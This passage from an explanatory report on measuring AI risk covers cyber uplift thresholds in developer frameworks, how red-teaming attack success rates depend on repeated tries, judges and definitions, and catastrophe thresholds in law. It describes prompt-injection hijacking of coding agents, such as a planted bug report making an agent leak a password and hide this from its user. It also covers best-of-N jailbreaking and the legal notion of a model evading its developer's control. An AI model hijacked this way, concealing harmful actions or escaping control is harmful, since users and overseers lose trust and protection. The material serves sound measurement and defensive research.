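| Google | Help with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm at severe scale | "sufficient uplift" |
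| Microsoft (High) | Help an attacker of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks | "meaningful uplift" |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their use | "material uplift" |

Suppose a test finds that novices complete 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with a model's help and 20 per cent without it. One assessor calls this meaningful uplift because the novices complete 50 per cent more tasks with the model. Another disagrees because they still fail most of the tasks. The assessors agree on the data, but Microsoft's phrase does not settle which of them is right.

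Uplift also depends on what an assessor compares the model with. Amazon's threshold refers to other publicly available research and tools, while OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. If a developer instead compares each model with the one before, five successive 20 per cent improvements may each look minor even though together they make the last model about 2.5 times as helpful as the original. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

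"Uplift" usually means an improvement in a person's performance, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also describes it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". If a model makes hackers twice as fast but all their attacks fail, it has improved their performance without causing any more harm.

Developers can fix an ambiguous threshold once someone points out the ambiguity. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research once referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would not necessarily double the rate of improvement. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) specified the rate of improvement.

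A few cyber thresholds contain numbers. Magic, an AI start-up, included in its threshold a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Another part of the threshold describes a talented computer science undergraduate who has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, given three months and $1 million for computing. This description specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget almost as precisely as an adversarial machine learning threat model would, but leaves the probability vague. Jackson and colleagues found that cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities, and they propose estimating them with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related events.

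*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of real cases with a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It reports patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose.

### Meta's outcomes

Meta's framework starts with three harmful cyber outcomes: an automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automated discovery and use of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from scams. For each outcome, Meta describes a threat scenario and then the abilities a model would need to make it happen.

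In Meta's break-in scenario, a model carries out the whole operation, such as stealing a company's most valuable secrets, quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. The ability that would enable this is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta therefore still relies on a test of ability, but it links the test to a specific harm.

An outcome does not include a probability either. Jackson and colleagues consider a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company a low-probability, high-impact event at present. They worry that focusing on such events could lead developers to overlook gradual changes in more common attacks.

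### From ability to likelihood

OpenAI's framework matches each capability threshold with a risk. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold is the ability to give novices enough help to create known threats. The matching risk is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with such weapons. Getting from the ability to the likelihood takes four premises:

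1. Some people want to cause this harm.
2. Most of them cannot do it now because they lack a particular ability.
3. A model above the threshold would give many of them that ability.
4. Other obstacles, such as a lack of materials, the model's safeguards or the police, would not stop them all.

If all four are true, releasing the model makes the harm more likely, and crossing the threshold can serve as a warning of that increase. Anthropic states the premise about missing ability in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold applies to AI that can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing these weapons.

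Testing a model provides evidence about what help it could give someone trying to cause harm. Researchers need evidence from outside the model to learn whether anyone wants to cause that harm, what is stopping them now, and what else might stop them.

A made-up example shows how much these questions matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to shut down a power grid. Ten of them have the skill, and each of those ten has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. A new model then raises the number with the skill to 200.

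| Situation | Expected attacks a year before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people want to attack and nothing else stops them | 0.1 | 2 |
| 100 people want to attack, with the same shares having the skill | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 people want to attack, but 95% of the newly skilled cannot reach the grid's controls | 0.1 | about 0.2 |

The model has the same ability in every row, so a capability test would give the same result for each. But the expected number of attacks after its release varies by a factor of ten. The increase ranges from about twofold in the last row to twentyfold in the first two.

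The main objection to using ability as a stand-in for likelihood is that a measure of ability often leaves out outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Touzet and colleagues raise this objection, as do Ziosi and colleagues. Ziosi and colleagues class a model's capabilities as a "risk source", ISO's term for anything with the potential to give rise to risk.

A result below the threshold can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Jackson and colleagues object to treating every model below the threshold as safe, as if danger began at a single point.

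### Why developers test ability

Developers can test a model's ability before release, so ability is a practical basis for a decision. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "measurable", meaning that the results of ability tests correspond closely to the potential for severe harm. Nobody can test how many people will attempt an attack next year, and there are few past cases to count. OpenAI also says that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

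Other industries do set limits on probability. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi and colleagues). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that some researchers want AI thresholds based on likelihood and impact too. Raman and colleagues caution that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce only a very broad range. If a regulator allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the estimate for a model ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the regulator could not tell from the estimate whether the model was within the limit.

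Raman and colleagues call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". It works better for deciding when to examine a model more closely than for making a final judgment about its risk, and OpenAI uses it partly in this way. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company also evaluates how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards in place.

OpenAI's model Astra illustrates the practical advantage, since OpenAI could conclude that the model met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities without estimating how probable an attack was. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Later that month, it reported that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, citing the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. On 1 September,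 it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The same wording can confuse a reader who expects a forecast. "Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and is compatible with a probability of 5 per cent or 95 per cent. "Critical" describes what Astra can do, whereas a "critical" CVSS score describes a single software flaw. Neither use means that an attack is likely.

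Ability is also becoming harder to test. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An assessor judging that argument still has to estimate likelihood and decide how large an increase is "significant".

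## Attack success rates in AI red teaming

Security specialists and machine learning researchers both use the term "red teaming" for trying out the attacks that a threat model describes. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The two fields now use it for different activities, which produce different kinds of results.

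### Two kinds of red team

NIST's glossary entry for *red team* reproduces a US government definition for cybersecurity. A red team is a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what damage a successful attack would do and which defences work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team and the organisation first agree on rules of engagement, which cover the targets, the limits and how the team will report any flaws.

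The software company with the coding agent might hire such a team to find out whether an outsider could copy its customer records. The team could deceive the help desk, reuse a stolen password or go through the agent. It would choose the easiest way, which might not involve the AI.

AI red teams usually focus on the model. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes testers who learn what a model is not supposed to do and then try different prompts to make it do that. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the term increasingly also covers provoking incorrect answers, so a chatbot could fail a red-team test by inventing a date. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the activity as third-party safety and security evaluation, which excludes a developer's own red team if read literally. CSET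 also reports that researchers disagree about whether an AI red team has to imitate an adversary.

Sinha and colleagues compared the stages of red teaming that appear in 69 papers on cybersecurity and 99 on AI. None of the cybersecurity papers mentioned a team attacking an AI component. None of the AI papers reported an attack on the ordinary software around the model, or the preparatory stage in which a team and its host settle the scope.

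Sinha and colleagues want to merge AI red teaming with cybersecurity red teaming, because an attacker will exploit the weakest point whether it is AI or ordinary software. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different, and that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues are clearly right in the case of the company's customer records. Their case is weaker for a chatbot that harms its users' mental health, since cybersecurity red teams have mostly dealt with harm to organisations, and they accept that such tests need psychologists or sociologists. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that testers focus too narrowly on models, neglecting the social setting as well as the rest of the software.

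### One success or a rate

Suppose the company's red team plants instructions in one bug report after another, and the 37th makes the agent reveal the server password. The company wanted to know whether a stranger could get the password, and the test showed that one could. The 36 failures hardly matter, because a real intruder could also have kept trying.

A statistician who wants to know how often the attack succeeds learns much less from such a report. One success in 37 attempts suggests a rate of about 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 0.1 to almost 10 per cent. If the team had reported the success without the failures, the statistician could not have estimated a rate.

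If a thousand reports had failed, the statistician could put the success rate for reports of that kind below about 0.3 per cent, but the next intruder might think of another kind. CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the search for examples an "existence proof". They think it is valuable, and they exempt it from their criticism of success rates because it isn't meant to measure anything.

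*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid this from its user. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest success rates.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
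|---|---|---|
| Did any attack succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 harmful goals achieved at least once | 35% | 100% |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers broke all 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which withstood 99.5 per cent of attempts. Someone who hears only that Claude Opus 4.5 was broken and someone who hears only the percentage could form opposite impressions of it. The rates help a company choose between the models, whereas the fact that attackers broke a model does not, because it is true of all 13.

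Even the share of attempts that succeed depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as the frequency of real attacks. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. This is a good reason to expect lower rates outside the competition, but "upper bound" is a little too strong, because the rates include the failures of inexperienced participants and a more skilled attacker might do better.

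### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft take their framework from the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they cannot observe directly. An attack success rate is a test result meant to estimate a quantity in the world, called the estimand. Researchers have to define the estimand before they can tell whether two rates are comparable.

The definition has three parts, which together form what the researchers call a probabilistic threat model. A success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. A distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how common each aim is. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints. Researchers also have to decide how to combine several tries at the same goal into one verdict. For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

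| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The agent sends the material the attacker wants to an outside address |
| Distribution of goals | 60% of attackers want passwords, 30% customer records and 10% source code |
| Conditions | The attacker knows which model the agent uses and can submit 100 bug reports |
| Estimand | The probability that at least one of the 100 reports achieves the attacker's goal |

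A real test only approximates the quantity it is meant to estimate. It uses a fixed list of requests to represent the distribution of goals, and a judge (a person, a search for certain phrases or another AI model) to approximate the success criterion. Two success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and both tests measure them accurately.

Papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the share of goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues, however, use it for the share of attempts that succeeded. A reader who compares rates from different papers may therefore be comparing goals with attempts.

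Test conditions can change an attack success rate more than the choice of model does. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest known attack on an agent running an Anthropic model from 2024 succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The first result reflected the weakness of the old attacks, as with the image-classifier defence that Uesato and colleagues broke.

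Success rates can also mislead when the test requests don't clearly ask for anything prohibited. One study reported success rates above 80 per cent for jailbreaks that asked two OpenAI models to break the company's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the study's ten political requests with those rules and found that complying would clearly break them in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list may show little more than that the model is helpful.

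### Repeated attempts

An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attacker who fails can ask again. Let *p* be the probability that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. As in the LEV formula for software flaws, subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The attacker therefore has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once.

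| Tries | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% |

A published study compared two methods of jailbreaking Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The first had a success rate of 0.89 and the second 0.31, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, and an automatic scorer picked the one most likely to count as a success. The second method got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two medical treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

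In a partial repeat of the experiment, a single answer was harmful about 20 per cent of the time under most settings. That is lower than the second method's 31 per cent, so the method that seemed better may have had no advantage on any one try. Because the two figures come from separate experiments, they can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repeating a request produces a harmful answer without any jailbreak. They took 160 plain requests from another study, collected 50 answers to each from a Llama 2 model, and found at least one harmful answer for 83 per cent of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on that model with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should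 show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

Llama 2 is an old model, and these percentages don't show how often attacks succeed against the models people use at the end of 2026. The argument does not depend on these figures, because the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and *p* can differ greatly between requests. Suppose method A has a 10 per cent chance of success on every request, while method B always works on 20 per cent of requests and never on the rest.

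| Tries per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 25 | 93% | 20% |

In a hypothetical comparison, Method B is twice as successful as Method A with one try but far less successful with 25. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the attack that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the 15th.

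The competition results show the same unevenness. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 goals. If the chance of success had been 0.5 per cent on every attempt, participants would have achieved about 80 per cent of the goals. They achieved 35 per cent, so their successes must have been concentrated on the easier goals.

Feng and colleagues propose a way to predict the success rate for many tries from a smaller test. They estimate how much *p* varies between requests and use this to calculate how quickly the share of requests without a success shrinks:

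share left after N tries ≈ share left after n tries × (n/N)^a

The exponent *a* is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 40 per cent of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries and *a* is 0.4, about 16 per cent will still not have succeeded after 1,000. When the method used 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The prediction holds only for the same kind of requests, attack, model and judge.

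The number of tries to assume depends on the attacker's situation. Someone running a model on their own computer can make thousands. Someone using a company's chatbot may lose the account after ten, and a fraudster who sends one email to each victim's AI assistant gets one try per victim. A developer could report the success rate for one, ten and 1,000 tries so that readers can choose the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.

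### The judge's mistakes

Even with the same requests and number of tries, the judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. The average measured rate is then

t × α + f × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured attack success rate is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Out of 100 answers from the first system, it recognises 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, so it flags 60 in total. Out of 100 from the second, it recognises 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly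 flags 8 harmless ones, so it flags 46.

A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring its errors separately for each system and each attack. They mention published results in which two judges ranked a pair of Anthropic models in opposite orders. The models' success rates were 24 and 40 per cent with one judge, and 64 and 36 per cent with the other.

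### Eight evaluators, the same answers

Judges can also differ because they have different ideas of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

Wan and colleagues then tested eight automated evaluators on the same answers. They sent 520 harmful requests to two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using each of two attacks. Wan labelled the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack by hand. The table gives the success rates for that attack according to Wan and five of the evaluators.

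| Who judged | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% |

For the same 520 answers from Llama 3, the eight evaluators gave success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. A researcher could conclude that Llama 2 was the weaker model from the HarmBench classifier alone, or that Llama 3 was from OpenAI Moderation alone. Wan's labels and the other six evaluators show little difference between the two models. The gap in the HarmBench results could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

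Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. When a request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two evaluators flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody. Other differences are errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that Wan did not count, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives only the answer, and it can flag a refusal just because it mentions bombs.

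Wan and colleagues distinguish between compliance, where the model does what the request asked, and harmful consequence, where the answer could cause harm. In the dispute over jailbreaks and impractical bomb-making instructions, each side uses a different one of these criteria, so the two sides could report different success rates for the same answers even if they agree on all the facts.

The attack success rate also depends on the scoring rule. One evaluator rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

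All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89 per cent), but nearly all of these were clear failures of the attack. At least one evaluator disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that Wan had labelled as successes, so the evaluators agreed least on the answers that determine the attack success rate.

Wan was the only human annotator and could not check every factual claim in the answers. Someone else might have labelled some answers differently, and the researchers treat the labels as a reference, not as the truth. The experiment used English requests from a single dataset and two old models. The review covered papers found in June 2025 at major conferences and in scholarly archives, so it may have missed company reports and preprints.

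Large differences were much less sensitive to the choice of evaluator. All eight evaluators rated the second attack more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Choosing between two models whose rates are a few points apart requires more than one evaluator, each checked against answers that people have labelled.

### From a success rate to harm

A carefully defined success rate estimates a conditional probability, which is how likely the system is to respond in a way that meets the success criterion if someone pursues a goal from the list with the stated knowledge and number of tries. Testers can use it to find out whether a new safeguard works, provided that they keep everything else the same and look for attacks suited to that safeguard.

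An average success rate across several attack goals can hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. If a developer lowered the average by blocking only the harmless email, users would be hardly any safer.

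Like a capability score, a success rate does not measure how many people will attempt an attack or what they want, so an assessor also needs that information to estimate real-world harm. If 0.5 per cent of attacks on an agent succeed and the agent reads 5,000 messages a day, it will be hijacked 25 times a day only if every message is an attack. None of the tests above measured what share of messages are attacks.

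The assessor also needs to know what happens after a success. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether an attacker could have found the same content with a web search. If the attacker could have, the marginal risk may be close to zero even when the success rate is 100 per cent. CSET adds that how much a model helps a hacker depends partly on the hacker's existing skill and on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone does not include.

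## Severity and the thresholds for catastrophe

An assessor who knows how often an attack succeeds, and what follows when it does, still has to rate how bad the result is. This is usually called "severity", but specialists use the word to rate different things.

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the benefits office's software and publishes the medical records of 10,000 applicants. A security engineer gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 and calls it "critical". The office's manager spends €200,000 on repairs and legal fees and records a "moderate" loss. A safety engineer looks for deaths and injuries, finds none and rates the harm "negligible". A sociologist discovers that many people with disabilities have stopped applying for help because they no longer trust the office, and calls the damage serious and lasting.

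The four ratings describe a technical flaw, a loss to an organisation, physical harm, and damage to people's rights and to a public institution, so they do not conflict. The engineer could have scored the flaw before anyone exploited it, but the other three ratings depend on what the intruder did. If a report lists only "severity: critical", readers have to guess which of the four it refers to.

### What counts as a catastrophe

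California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

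The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a hacker closely supervises a model throughout a cyberattack that kills 100 people, the attack may fall outside the definition. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

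New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold from California's, requiring the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The state then amended the law, and its new definition matches California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the text of an amending bill, a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

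OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set these thresholds high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied it to its model Astra in September.

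OpenAI (2026) published the other threshold in May, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws. The risks of "severe harm" in that framework include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. An accident that kills 60 people would therefore count as severe harm under this framework but fall far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's other document. The company acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

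In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set an even higher threshold for deaths, but their threshold for financial losses is lower than the Preparedness Framework's. They surveyed experts, who rated harms from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy.

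| Source | Term | People | Money | Money per person at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in damages | $10 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | About $100 million |
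| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | $20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million killed | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last column shows the money divided by the number of people. The figure for the Preparedness Framework is based on the assumption that "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

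Three imaginary events show how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Event | SB 53 | Preparedness Framework | Delphi survey's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | Catastrophic | Below severe | Minor |
| A model acting alone attacks hospitals, and 5,000 patients die | Catastrophic | Severe | Severe |
| Criminals use a model in a million separate scams that take $2,000 each | Not catastrophic | Below severe | Severe |

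The chemical attack is "catastrophic" under SB 53 because serious injuries count. On the survey's scale it is "minor", a level that covers severe injuries without loss of life. The survey's scale also ranks the scams above the chemical attack, while SB 53's definition excludes the scams because they are not a single incident, even though they cost $2 billion.

Summaries can introduce further differences. Davis Wright Tremaine shortens California's threshold to "50+ deaths" and New York's original one to "100+ deaths", omitting serious injuries from both. A reader who relied on its summary would wrongly conclude that the chemical attack does not qualify in California.

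### The implied price of a death

The last column shows how many dollars of damage would be as bad as one death if each source's two thresholds were equally bad. The figure is $20 million for California and $100,000 for the survey, a 200-fold difference.

None of these sources states such a value, and there are good reasons not to infer one. The word "or" lets an event qualify on deaths alone or on money alone, so choosing the numbers did not require deciding how many dollars equal a life. In California, the same reading would also value a serious injury at the same $20 million as a death, which few people would defend.

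The history of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. A California Assembly document on an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 people or $1 billion. Legislators later halved the number of people but kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied value per person from $10 million to $20 million. They were much more likely trying to cover smaller incidents than revaluing human life.

The implied value varies within the survey's scale. "Substantial" harm goes up to 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. At the threshold for "catastrophic", the figure is a tenth of that. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death. They raised it after a pilot test, partly because estimates of the damage from some existing risks already exceed $10 billion a year. The "severe" level still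 ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

Separate thresholds can also miss an event that does several kinds of damage. If a cyberattack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property, it falls below both of California's thresholds. If each death is valued at $20 million, the combined harm is $1.7 billion.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi survey in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing participants the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

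The survey covered 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Participants rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, a participant might give 40 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe", 10 to "catastrophic" and the remaining 20 to lower levels.

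They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they are doing and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic.

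| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Under 10% |

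Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but all 24 still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they accept that participants may have imagined different policies.

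The average severity is less informative than the chance of catastrophe. A risk equally likely to cause "substantial" or "severe" harm has an average of 3.5, the same as a risk with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance of "substantial" harm. Competitive dynamics can therefore have the same average as dangerous capabilities but a lower chance of catastrophe.

The survey's participants also rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as the most vulnerable. "Vulnerability" here meant how exposed a group is to a risk and how much it would suffer, not a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Participants gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

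When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their expertise, no risk got more than 27 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture.

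### How to read "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe"

An outcome could count as catastrophic by reaching the top level in just one of the scale's ten areas of harm, which included physical harm, financial loss, discrimination, democracy and privacy. The most common misreading would therefore be that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people in 18 different ways. Saeri and colleagues warn that participants may have focused on whichever area was easiest to quantify, and may have pictured different chains of events leading to the same level.

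Suppose two experts both give false information a 13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One imagines investors losing $100 billion after a fake announcement, and the other imagines a civil war. Each might think the other's event very unlikely, but their shared use of the word "catastrophe" hides that disagreement.

The anchors, the examples that define each level, also vary in severity within a level. Saeri and colleagues point out that permanent authoritarian rule, which counts as catastrophic, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Lower on the scale, a privacy breach affecting just over a million people counts as "severe", the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. The lowest catastrophic financial loss, $100 billion, is labelled "economic collapse" but is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who relied on that label would give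 a much lower probability than one who relied on the dollar figure.

The probabilities also cannot be added together. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. If a single event would trigger all 18, that chance would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

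The estimates may be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants rated only their own specialities, which may have increased this effect. They were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The researchers describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10 per cent only as a convenient reference level.

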